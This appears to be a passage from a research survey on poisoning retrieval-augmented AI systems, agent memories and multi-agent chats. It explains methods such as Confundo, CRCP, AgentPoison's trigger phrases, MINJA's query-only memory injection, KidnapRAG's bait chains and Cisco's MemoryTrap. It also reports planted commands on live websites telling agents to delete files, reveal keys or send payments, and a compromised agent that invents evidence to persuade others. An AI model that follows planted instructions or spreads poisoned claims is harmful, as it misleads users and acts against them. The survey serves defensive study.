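The first chunk now contains roughly 90 words about other companies, followed by the question. It may still resemble the user's question enough for the retriever to return it, but it contains no answer. The second chunk contains the report about Cook, followed by more of the original page. It no longer opens with the question, and the unrelated text moves its embedding away from the subject of OpenAI's leadership. If the system retrieves only three chunks and three about Sam Altman score higher, the model never receives the name Cook.

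Each chunk therefore meets at most one of the two conditions. Zou and colleagues had already shown in tests on Natural Questions that either half alone does worse than the two together.

A cut can also fall inside the false claim and separate Cook's name from the job. If the passage is equally likely to start anywhere in a chunk and the chunks do not overlap, the chance that a cut splits a text of $L$ tokens in chunks of $C$ tokens is

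$$\frac{L-1}{C} \qquad (L \le C)$$

A 50-token passage has a 38 per cent chance of being split when documents are cut into 128-token chunks. Larger chunks split fewer passages, but they surround an intact passage with more unrelated text.

### Writing text that survives the cut

Hu and colleagues restore the attack by training a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the planted texts. The attacker has no access to the target system and cannot query it, so the training uses substitutes: three publicly available encoders and a second copy of the small model to answer questions. For each text $p$, the training program computes a reward

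$$R(p) = R_{\text{ret}} + R_{\text{gen}} + R_{\text{lex}} + R_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first two terms correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions. $R_{\text{lex}}$ measures whether both still hold when the question is worded differently, and $R_{\text{ppl}}$ favours fluent writing. To prepare for chunking, the program cuts each text at a random point and rewards the model for the better of the two pieces:

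$$\max\big(R(p_{\text{prefix}}),\, R(p_{\text{suffix}})\big)$$

The model can earn a high reward only if at least one piece works wherever the text is cut. It learns to write roughly 30 words that link the answer to the question's main terms more than once.

In the main test, Hu and colleagues planted one text per question in documents cut into 128-token chunks, and the system retrieved three chunks. On questions about the Harry Potter books, Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer 88 per cent of the time with Confundo's texts and 54 per cent with those of AuthChain, the second most successful attack. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words, too long for one chunk, so its score shows that a text can survive cutting without special training if it repeats its evidence.

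When Hu and colleagues also left out the document-processing part of the training, the ASR fell from 88 to about 60 per cent, although the retriever still returned a planted chunk for 91 per cent of questions. The drop therefore came mainly from cases where the model received a planted chunk but did not give the attacker's answer. A drop of this size is plausible because a 40-token text has about a 30 per cent chance of being split, and if the attack failed every time that happened, the ASR would be about 61 per cent.

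Rewording the users' questions lowered Confundo's ASR by only seven points, while the ASR of the older attacks fell by a further 40 to 50 per cent. In tests by Zou and colleagues, rewording had lowered PoisonedRAG's ASR by only 6 to 12 points. They had planted five intact texts for each question, so an attack could still succeed if one or two of them dropped out of the top five.

Attackers can also hide text in long web pages. Hu and colleagues built a homepage for an invented academic and added text to its source code, formatted so that visitors could not see it. A RAG system that had copied the page without the hidden text could answer 40 questions about the person, but only two when the text was included. The researchers present this as a way for site owners to deter unauthorised copying, but a dishonest site owner could use the same method.

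### Rerankers and newer models

Many systems add a reranker after retrieval. It reads the question and each chunk together instead of comparing their separate vectors, gives each pair a new score, and passes on only the best few chunks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (June 2026), Nie, Li and colleagues tested older attacks on systems with and without chunking and reranking, using six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max.

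Across the models and the three usual benchmarks, black-box PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 84–93 per cent with retrieval alone, but only 12–17 per cent with chunking and reranking. The ASR of Joint-GCG, a later attack that uses gradients to optimise a text for both the retriever and the answering model, fell from 88–96 per cent to 27–37 per cent.

Nie and colleagues explain part of the fall by comparing the best chunk $c$ of a planted document $D$ with the whole document:

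$$\mathrm{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c}\, S(Q,c)}{S(Q,D)}$$

They estimate that a chunk needs a ratio of at least 0.70 to survive reranking. With 128-character chunks, PoisonedRAG's median ratio was 0.32. But those chunks hold only about 20 words, fewer than a single PoisonedRAG passage, so they split every planted text. With 512-character chunks, the median was about 0.71, so roughly half the planted documents should have survived.

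It is unclear why PoisonedRAG failed so often. The main comparison seems to use 512-character chunks, since its results for Nie and colleagues' own attack match those they report for that size. Nie and colleagues say that rerankers prefer coherent passages that answer the question, but a PoisonedRAG text states the question and then answers it. Hu and colleagues found that a reranker made little difference. Confundo kept an attack success rate of 78 per cent, and AuthChain kept 55 per cent.

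Nie and colleagues' figures also need some caution. In the test without chunking, GPT-4o gave the correct answer to 33 per cent of Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG and the attacker's answer to 88 per cent, so at least a fifth of the replies must have been counted as giving both answers. They also claim an ASR of at least 91.5 per cent for their own attack over a range of settings, but their table shows 71 per cent at one end of that range. The evidence supports a large drop in PoisonedRAG's success rate in some pipelines, but not a general estimate of 12 to 17 per cent.

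Their own attack, CRCP, largely removes the protection. It optimises a document across several chunk sizes with randomly shifted boundaries, and includes a substitute reranker's score in the optimisation. The attacker needs an open reranker of the same general type as the target's, but not the target's parameters. CRCP succeeded on 89 to 96 per cent of questions in the full pipeline, and on 70 to 86 per cent even when 128-character chunks split almost everything. Against TrustRAG, which nearly stopped two attacks in the 2025 benchmark, CRCP had an ASR of 68 to 79 per cent.

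Another common design combines vector search with BM25. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) found that this hybrid retrieval cut the success of gradient-guided attacks from 38 per cent to zero in 50 attempts. When the attacker optimised for both methods, 20 to 44 per cent of attacks succeeded. The drop to zero fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that gibberish passages fail against BM25. Texts written in ordinary words from the question don't have this weakness, and Confundo's texts reached the top results almost every time under both BM25 and a hybrid retriever.

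Newer models alone made less difference than these changes to retrieval. The 2025 benchmark tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and found all of them substantially vulnerable. Claude resisted noticeably better than the rest, particularly when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer. Confundo's attack success rate stayed between 86 and 92 per cent across models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though a model with only 0.6 billion parameters wrote the planted texts. GPT-5.2 was no safer in the PURPOSE tests without a consistency check.

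### A wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed commercial chatbots recommending a smart wristband that did not exist. The wristband, called Apollo-9, supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and black-hole-level battery life. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), a marketing insider made it up in one afternoon at CCTV's request. China Daily instead credits the invention to reporters from China Media Group, CCTV's parent.

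The insider used Liqing, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site. Liqing automatically published expert reviews, industry rankings and customer feedback for the wristband, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in TechRepublic's *China Probe*. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports more than ten fake articles and says that two AI models ranked the product highly within days. China Media Project reports that one popular chatbot recommended it within hours and that several did three days later.

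The speed suggests that the chatbots found the articles by searching the web, since developers do not normally retrain a model within hours. If so, the planted pages met both the retrieval and generation conditions in live systems whose inner workings the insider did not know. However, CCTV was making a television demonstration, and the reports do not include an ASR, the number of questions the team asked, or how often the chatbots left Apollo-9 out.

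The target was also easy because nobody had written about Apollo-9 before, so no genuine page could contradict the invented ones. A search for good wristbands would return many honest reviews of other products, but those would not show that Apollo-9 was fictitious. The true texts added in the 2025 benchmark worked because they stated the answer to a factual question, but a request for a recommendation has no single answer.

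The broadcast led news sites to report that the wristband was fake, which provided the missing evidence. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still received the recommendation a day later, but that most chatbots have since stated that the product is not real. The chatbots may have found the news reports, or their operators may have intervened.

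CCTV was imitating an existing trade. Marketers call it generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI systems will cite it. Much of GEO is ordinary promotion, but some firms flood the web with fabricated reviews. China Media Project gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform, though that guarantee is a sales claim.

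The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from the GEO firm. The firm used AI to write articles around chosen search terms and posted them from thousands of accounts. During that period, several AI assistants put the manufacturer at the top of their lists of recommended boilers. The case shows that planted pages can change a ranking, but not that the assistants repeated a falsehood, since the manufacturer exists and its boilers may be good.

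### A hot-dog champion and cloned shops

A similar test took place outside China. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes how blog posts influence chatbots, citing Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter who used the technique to present himself as the best hot-dog eater in journalism. As with Apollo-9, he chose a subject that hardly anyone else had written about.

Search specialists call such a gap a data void. Few people ask about hot-dog eating among journalists, but unusual questions are common as a group. According to BGR, Google said that about 15 per cent of searches in 2025 had never been made before. BGR also cites a December 2025 study by Ahrefs, an AI marketing firm, which found that ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists for about 67 per cent of its recommendations. Of the more than 1,000 blog posts ChatGPT cited, nearly 80 per cent had been updated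 that year. A planted page is new, so a preference for recent pages helps the attacker.

A case with real victims is harder to classify. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* relays a Guardian report that ChatGPT directed shoppers to copies of British retailers' websites, including those of Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Shoppers who ordered from the copies lost money and exposed their payment details. Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, supplied the findings. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and stopped trading independently, and scammers took advantage of this to attract people still looking for its website.

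ChatGPT recommended the fake shop pages, but researchers only suspect that the scammers built them to poison AI systems. The scammers may have copied the shops to deceive people and ordinary search engines, and ChatGPT may have found the copies in the same way. The shopper lost money either way, but counting ordinary web fraud as knowledge poisoning would overstate how often attackers target RAG systems.

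### Planted instructions on live websites

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint also reported ten hidden commands to AI agents on public websites, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One command was not to answer questions about the page, and another was to credit a particular person and recommend his consulting work. The more dangerous ones were to delete files, reveal a secret access key or send $5,000 through PayPal.

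The instructions Forcepoint found are indirect prompt injections, not knowledge poisoning, and several used stock phrases that a simple filter could find. The harm they could do depends on the agent's permissions. For example, an assistant that can only summarise a page cannot send a payment. Forcepoint's discovery shows that people are publishing such instructions, but not that any agent carried them out.

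The two kinds of attack can serve the same commercial purpose. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the system answers correctly but also recommends the attacker's website. Each planted text combines an instruction to recommend the site with common words and an optimised string that help the retriever find the text. The attacker does not need to know what users will ask, but does need the retriever's parameters and enough planted texts to make up 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, or 5,000 texts for every million documents. The Apollo-9 demonstration needed only a dozen or so articles because it aimed at one narrow subject.

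## Agents that search in steps and keep memories

A basic RAG system searches once, answers, and keeps nothing. An agent can read its first results and search again with a new query before it answers. Many agents also store what they learn for later tasks. The extra searches can protect an agent by turning up evidence against a planted text. Stored memories help an attacker, because a falsehood that the agent accepts once can affect its answers weeks later.

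*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, describes memory with two operations. Let $M_{t-1}$ be the memory before session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request, and $\tau_t$ the record of what the agent did and read during the session. Then

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

At the start of the session, $\rho$ retrieves the memories $c_t$ that the agent will read. At the end, $U$ updates the memory. Retrieval often compares embeddings, as in RAG, so a poisoned memory still has to resemble the later request. The update step gives the attacker a new opportunity. *SMSR* (2026) points out that an agent adds to its memory during normal work, so attackers can exploit the same process that makes memory useful. Anyone who can ask the agent a question, or publish a page it reads, may influence what it stores.

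### Records that wait for a trigger phrase

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that store each past task as a request paired with its solution. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the pairs with the most similar requests and uses their solutions as examples. The attacker adds a few pairs in which the request contains a short trigger phrase and the solution is harmful, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. The agent works normally until someone sends a request containing the phrase.

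The phrase has to make the retriever return the poisoned pairs whatever else the request contains. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a phrase $x$ that moves requests to an otherwise empty region of the embedding space and keeps them close together there. Let $E$ be the encoder, $q_1,\dots,q_n$ sample requests, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ the centres of the clusters that genuine requests form, and $\bar e$ the average embedding of the sample requests with the phrase added. They minimise

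$$-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i,j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus x)-c_i\rVert \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus x)-\bar e\rVert$$

The first term rewards distance from genuine requests, the second penalises spread, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search swaps tokens using gradients, as HotFlip does. It favours phrases that read naturally and lead the model to the harmful action.

Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 among a health-record agent's 700 experiences. On average, all the retrieved records were poisoned in 81 per cent of tests, and the attack had its intended final effect in 63 per cent. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80 per cent, which matches only the retrieval figure. Accuracy on requests without the trigger phrase fell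 by less than one point.

Even 63 per cent may be too high. When the health-record agent ran on Llama 3, it chose the harmful action in only 8 to 22 per cent of cases after retrieving poisoned records, but the reported rate of final harm was 66 to 69 per cent. That agent failed 62 to 67 per cent of its tasks without any attack, so the reported harm may include ordinary failures.

The attack also works only if the attacker can write to the memory and the trigger phrase appears in a request. An outsider often lacks the access needed for either. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker could edit Wikipedia pages or exploit a memory hosted by another company. Editing Wikipedia would work for an agent that retrieves its articles, but not for one that retrieves only records of its own past tasks.

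### Planting records by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) showed that an attacker needs neither. In the paper's attack, MINJA, the attacker only asks questions, as an ordinary user would, and the agent itself writes the poisoned records to its memory. The main assumption is that all users share one memory.

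Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's data whenever a doctor asks about patient A. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under B. The agent's reasoning repeats this claim and then looks up B. The agent stores the question and the reasoning together.
2. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent retrieves its earlier record as an example and repeats the reasoning, so it needs less prompting.
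3. After four or five cuts, nothing remains of the note. The newest record pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that looks up B.

When a doctor later asks about A, the retriever can return this record because the question stored in it resembles the doctor's. The agent then follows the record's reasoning as an example.

Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of a victim term and a target term in each of six set-ups. Injection success is the percentage of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of later test questions about the victim term for which the agent produced that reasoning. Both figures are averages.

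| Agent's task | Model | Injection success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patients swapped | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Health records, medicines swapped | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Online shopping, products swapped | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Online shopping, products swapped | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100 | 68.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100 | 68.9 |

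Later accounts usually summarise these results as injection success above 95 per cent and attack success above 70 per cent. Overall, injection success averaged 98.2 per cent and attack success averaged 76.8 per cent, but attack success was below 70 per cent in three of the six set-ups.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, call MINJA's test conditions idealised. They repeated the patient swap with an agent that retrieved three records per question. With an empty memory, the ASR was 62 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the victim patient, the ASR fell to 7 per cent and zero. It rose again, to 38 and 27 per cent, when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, because lower-ranked poisoned records then reached the model.

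Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's questions with 30 to 50 from other users, so the memory was not empty throughout. In a separate test, raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut the ASR from 69 to 31 per cent for swapped patients, but only from 99 to 98 per cent for shopping on GPT-4o. In the main test, however, none of the other users' questions mentioned the victim term. Whether the memory holds correct records about the same patient may therefore matter more than its size.

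Sunil and colleagues also made the attack harder without making the test more realistic. Their attacker planted two records at first and four in later tests, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 different attack questions for each pair of patients. Their agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so any note left over in a record lowered its rank. They tested only one pair of patients and one question. A rate such as 6.67 per cent also cannot come from the 50 trials they describe. They expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records, but such a system might still hold few records about a particular patient.

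Both groups had trouble filtering out the poisoned records. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious questions. A prompt written to detect swapped patients caught 131 of 135 attack questions in the patient test, but none of the 135 in the shopping test. A general prompt caught 123 in the patient test but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. Sunil and colleagues had the model help score each record's trustworthiness before storing it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records and so learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 records, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score.

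### How a second search helps, and how an attacker redirects it

In the tests by Zou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG was least effective against an agent that could search several times. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, posted July 2026) gives an example of how such an agent recovers. The agent was asked whether two plants, Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya, are both orchids. Its first search returned a poisoned text with a false answer. The agent noted that the information conflicted and searched for the second plant. A complex question gives an agent a plan to return to, and each further search is another chance to compare a suspicious claim with genuine text.

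KidnapRAG tries to change the plan. The attacker first puts the target question to the system and notes the search queries it displays, since some commercial research agents show them to users. The attacker then publishes three kinds of document:

- A bait document opens with one of those queries so that the retriever returns it. It claims that the original search term is invalid and recommends searching for something else, an invented subject.
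- Chain-link documents cover the invented subject. Each gives a reason to continue and recommends another search, which leads to the next document.
- The final document instructs the agent to give the attacker's answer.

Only the bait has to compete with genuine texts. The later documents have no competition because nobody else has written about the invented subject, as with the fake reviews of the Apollo-9 wristband. The attacker can also reuse these later documents for other questions, writing only new bait for each.

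Choi and colleagues tested two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, with two open models each. The questions came from HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks, where each answer requires several facts. For each attack, they planted five documents for every search query they had observed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of replies containing the attacker's answer, first for PoisonedRAG and then for KidnapRAG.

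| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 8 / 39 | 10 / 66 | 2 / 54 |
| ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 / 64 | 4 / 78 | 0 / 62 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 4 / 51 | 5 / 57 | 2 / 46 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9 / 23 | 7 / 53 | 2 / 39 |

The comparison favours KidnapRAG. PoisonedRAG works by making a wrong answer believable, but the attacker's answer in these tests was a harmful response, whose wording Choi and colleagues withhold, rather than a believable wrong answer to each question. PoisonedRAG therefore had little chance of succeeding here. It still cut the share of correct answers by 7 to 24 percentage points in every combination. Searching again therefore kept the attacker's answer out of most replies, but often did not lead the agent to the correct one.

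The sequence itself matters. When Choi and colleagues merged the three kinds of text into one document, the ASR on HotpotQA fell from 39 to 12 per cent for ReAct with Qwen2.5-32B, and from 51 to 6 per cent for WebThinker with QwQ-32B. Longer chains did not always work better. With QwQ-32B, the ASR was 19 per cent without chain-link documents, 51 per cent with three and 31 per cent with four.

Hiding the agent's search queries gives limited protection. When the attacker could not see them, KidnapRAG still succeeded on 30 to 38 per cent of questions with QwQ-32B and 23 to 33 per cent with DeepSeek-R1-32B. RAGDefender, a filter that removes suspect texts after retrieval, cut the attack success rate on HotpotQA to 10 per cent for QwQ-32B and 4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. But with ReAct and Qwen2.5-32B, the same filter raised the rate from 39 to 47 per cent.

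The last document in KidnapRAG's chain is a command, so the attack ends in indirect prompt injection. An attacker could presumably end the chain with a false fact instead. Choi and colleagues assume that the search system has indexed the planted documents. On the open web, the bait would also have to outrank established pages.

### Deployed products

Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cisco later named the attack MemoryTrap. It begins when a user asks the agent to set up a downloaded project. The agent offers to install the software packages the project needs, and the user approves. A script in one of the packages then overwrites the memory files of all the user's projects.

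The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. The agent therefore read a poisoned memory every time, as part of its instructions, even if the memory didn't resemble the user's question. When the researchers asked a poisoned agent where to store a secret access key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source code and gave no security warning. Cisco presents example conversations but doesn't report a success rate.

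Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives a poisoned memory less authority, but a script can still change the file. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user and any script running as the user, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This position is defensible for this attack, since a malicious script with the user's permissions can do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory.

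An attacker may not need to run a script. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single email plants a memory that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a threat model Forcepoint published in August 2026, Faizan describes a hypothetical company travel assistant that reads a web page about flight disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names a fake firm as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant stores this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake firm.

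Faizan proposes giving each new memory a risk score before storing it. The score rises by 30 points if the text contains an instruction to remember something for the future, by 30 if it introduces an unknown contact, by 40 if it contradicts an existing memory, and by 20 if it concerns a sensitive matter such as payments. The system would then reject a high-scoring memory or ask the user to confirm it. This would probably catch the fake travel firm. But a real change of provider would get many of the same points, so the user would have to settle the conflict. A false statement about an unfamiliar subject might get no points at all.

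TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Forcepoint's threat model illustrates the attack only with a short program that finds and repeats phrases by fixed rules, without a language model, so it provides no evidence about how any product behaves.

Attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely, and most demonstrations come from researchers, according to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia (IT Pro, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). But some companies already use it for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button sends the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source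 or to recommend it first. The count covers attempts and does not show how many assistants stored the instruction.

### When several agents read one memory

Suppose five agents share a memory, and one of them finds the planted report that Tim Cook runs OpenAI and saves the claim as a short note. When the other four receive a question about OpenAI, they retrieve the note and answer from it. The first agent has accidentally poisoned the shared memory, which the others use as a knowledge base.

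The agent wrote the note in its own words, so a filter trained on the style of planted texts may not recognise it. Deleting the original report leaves the note in place. Unless the note records where its claim came from, an investigator can trace the claim only as far as the agent that wrote it. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes a similar problem as "trust laundering", in which untrusted data is mixed with trusted data and the agent treats both as legitimate.

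Some workplace products already have this structure. *MemPoison* (2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for the messaging service Slack that serves all members of a channel and builds a shared memory of their conversations. A message from any member, or from a hijacked account, can therefore influence what the agent later tells the others. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that group chats in AutoGen, a toolkit for building agent teams, have the same weakness because every agent in the chat reads the same message history.

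Separate memories would contain the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites earlier experiments in which poison spread more readily through shared memories than through separate ones. But the hospital agent that Sunil and colleagues tested shares its memory because one doctor's past questions help it answer another's. Splitting the memory by user would protect the other doctors from a poisoned record, but it would also deprive them of the correct ones.

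## First simulations of false knowledge passing between agents, 2024

In 2023, a common reason for using several models on one task was to have them correct each other. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) describes a method in which copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The debates produced better results than a single model on six kinds of task, and the final answers were less likely to contain false facts that the models were unsure of. This is probably because a model tends to guess differently each time, so the copies' errors conflict and the debate exposes them.

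This protection is weaker if one agent keeps repeating the same error. In 2024, three groups put such an agent into a team and measured how many honest agents adopted its claims. They used small or cheap models of the time, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey mainly of work from 2022 to 2025, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) still describe research on the risks of interaction between agents as largely exploratory.

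### A persuasive agent with a false belief

In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated a chat platform that hosts agents from different developers. The platform writes every agent's prompt, so an attacker cannot instruct an agent to lie but can alter the model before uploading it. Ju and colleagues did this in two stages.

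Ju and colleagues first made the agent persuasive. They had the model answer each of a set of questions twice, once briefly and once at length with supporting evidence. They then trained it to prefer the long answers, using a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable. The agent learned to support its claims with evidence, inventing it if necessary.

They then gave the agent a false fact with ROME, a method for editing the facts stored in a model. ROME treats one layer of the model as a lookup table that maps a vector for a subject to a vector that carries facts about it. To add the false fact that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football, ROME finds a vector that produces the answer "football" and adjusts the layer's weights so that Lofton's name maps to it. The agent then states the falsehood without being instructed to.

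In the main test, five agents running on the same model talked for three rounds in a chatroom where each could read every message. The compromised agent was one of the five and spoke first. Ju and colleagues used 1,000 false facts from each of two collections, CounterFact and zsRE. The table shows how often agents gave the false answer, in per cent.

| Model and collection | Compromised agent alone | Compromised agent in the team | Honest agents | Honest agents, without persuasion training of the attacker |
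|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, CounterFact | 99 | 63 | 42 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 81 | 80 | 38 | 36 |
| Gemma 7B, CounterFact | 93 | 62 | 51 | 47 |
| Vicuna 7B, zsRE | 90 | 54 | 43 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 73 | 44 | 22 | 19 |
| Gemma 7B, zsRE | 66 | 50 | 40 | 37 |

Unaltered models gave these false answers at most 5 per cent of the time when nobody had suggested them. The share of honest agents giving the false answer rose gradually over the rounds of discussion. The discussion also affected the compromised agent, which usually gave the false answer less often in the team than alone.

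Persuasion training made a large difference only with Vicuna, and a separate test on single models helps explain why. When the prompt stated the false answer without evidence, Vicuna repeated it for 48 per cent of the CounterFact questions, and invented evidence raised this to 87 per cent. Gemma repeated 96 per cent of the false answers without evidence, so persuasion could add very little.

Some honest agents may have picked up the wording of the claim more than the claim itself. When Ju and colleagues reworded the CounterFact questions, the share of false answers fell from 42 to 27 per cent with Vicuna and from 51 to 29 per cent with Gemma. On zsRE, rewording made little difference.

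The attack was somewhat weaker in larger teams. With Vicuna on CounterFact, the rate of false answers was 46 per cent with one honest agent, 42 per cent with four and 29 per cent with nine. The attack worked best when the compromised agent spoke at random points, with 49 to 57 per cent of the honest agents' answers false. Ju and colleagues say that speaking first works better than speaking last because the opening message frames the discussion. This held for Vicuna and Gemma, but Llama 3 showed the reverse, with 38 per cent for speaking first and 49 per cent for speaking last.

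Insulting falsehoods spread less, appearing in between 10 and 18 per cent of the honest agents' answers. Ju and colleagues credit the models' safety training, but many of these falsehoods also made no sense. One gave "dumpster diving" as the location of the mountain Aconcagua, and a model could reject that without recognising an insult.

### From the chatroom back to the knowledge base

Ju and colleagues also tested whether a falsehood could outlast the conversation. Some agents save their chat histories and retrieve from them later, so a message can become a document in a knowledge base. With the OpenAI example, the process would work as follows:

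1. The compromised agent tells the chatroom that Tim Cook runs OpenAI and invents evidence for it. Some honest agents repeat the claim.
2. An honest agent saves the conversation. Its software splits the history into 15 messages, one for each of the five agents in each of the three rounds, and stores an embedding of each. The same store holds conversations about hundreds of other subjects.
3. The conversation ends, and the compromised agent has no further part in the process.
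4. Somebody asks the honest agent who runs OpenAI. The retriever returns the messages most similar to the question, which probably come from the conversation about OpenAI.
5. The agent reads those messages and answers "Tim Cook".

When the retriever returned ten messages, agents using Vicuna gave the false answer to 41 per cent of the CounterFact questions, those using Llama 3 to 40 per cent and those using Gemma to 51 per cent. These rates were almost the same as in the original conversations. On zsRE, the rates were 32 per cent for Vicuna and 28 per cent for Gemma, both lower than in the conversations, and 26 per cent for Llama 3, which was slightly higher.

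The attacker did not have to optimise a string to meet the retrieval condition, because the agents' messages already discussed the fact needed to answer the later question. The messages also had little competition, since the store held no other conversation about that fact. False answers would probably be less common in a knowledge base with several genuine documents on the subject, as they were in the 2025 benchmark when correct texts were added.

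Removing the original source might not fix the store, just as it might not fix notes in a shared memory. The compromised agent wrote only three of the 15 messages, and honest agents may have repeated the claim in the other 12. The results do not show whose messages led to the false answers.

Ju and colleagues say in one place that the store held all 1,000 conversations and in another that it held 800, with 200 kept for testing. The results make sense only if the store included the conversation about each test question, because otherwise no stored message would contain the false answer. Ju and colleagues also stopped after one later question. The cycle could repeat if the agent took its answer into a new chatroom and others saved that conversation, but they did not test this.

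### Six agents in five layouts

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five network topologies, which determined whose answers each agent could read. Each network had six agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One was an attacker, prompted to give wrong answers, invent reasons for them and try to persuade the others. Every agent answered alone in round 1. In each of the next nine rounds, it read its own and its neighbours' latest answers and reasons, then answered again.

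The agents judged whether 153 factual statements were true or false. The table shows the percentage of the five honest agents' answers that were correct, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the attacker's estimated share of the messages an honest agent received, not counting that agent's own earlier answers.

| Topology | Round 1 (before any exchange) | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Attacker's share of messages |
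|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93 | 91 | 87 | 84 | 10% |
| Fully connected | 94 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 20% |
| Cycle | 94 | 89 | 83 | 78 | 20% |
| Binary tree | 94 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 17% |
| Star | 95 | 89 | 76 | 67 | 33% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected teams are less safe. The results for the star and the chain fit this, but the fully connected team, which has the most connections, came second. It came first in another test that used school mathematics problems.

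The attacker's position probably explains much of the ranking. The centrality scores that Yu and colleagues report match an attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the centre of the star. They also imply that the star's outer agents exchanged messages around a ring, unlike those in an ordinary star. The shares in the last column are based on this interpretation. In the chain, only one honest agent read the attacker's messages directly. All five did in both the star and the fully connected team, but each had only two honest neighbours for comparison in the star, compared with four in the fully connected team.

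The tree does worse than this estimate suggests, so the share of messages cannot fully explain the results. But the chain's good result may depend on the attacker's position. An attacker in the middle of the chain would have had two neighbours, as in the cycle, and the chain might have lost much of its advantage.

Distance also seems to help. The sixth agent was farthest from the attacker in the chain but next to it in the cycle, and its accuracy was about ten points lower in the cycle. A fully connected team is safe only when it has few attackers. On the mathematics problems, the team's accuracy was 89 per cent with no attacker, 86 per cent with one and 44 per cent with five.

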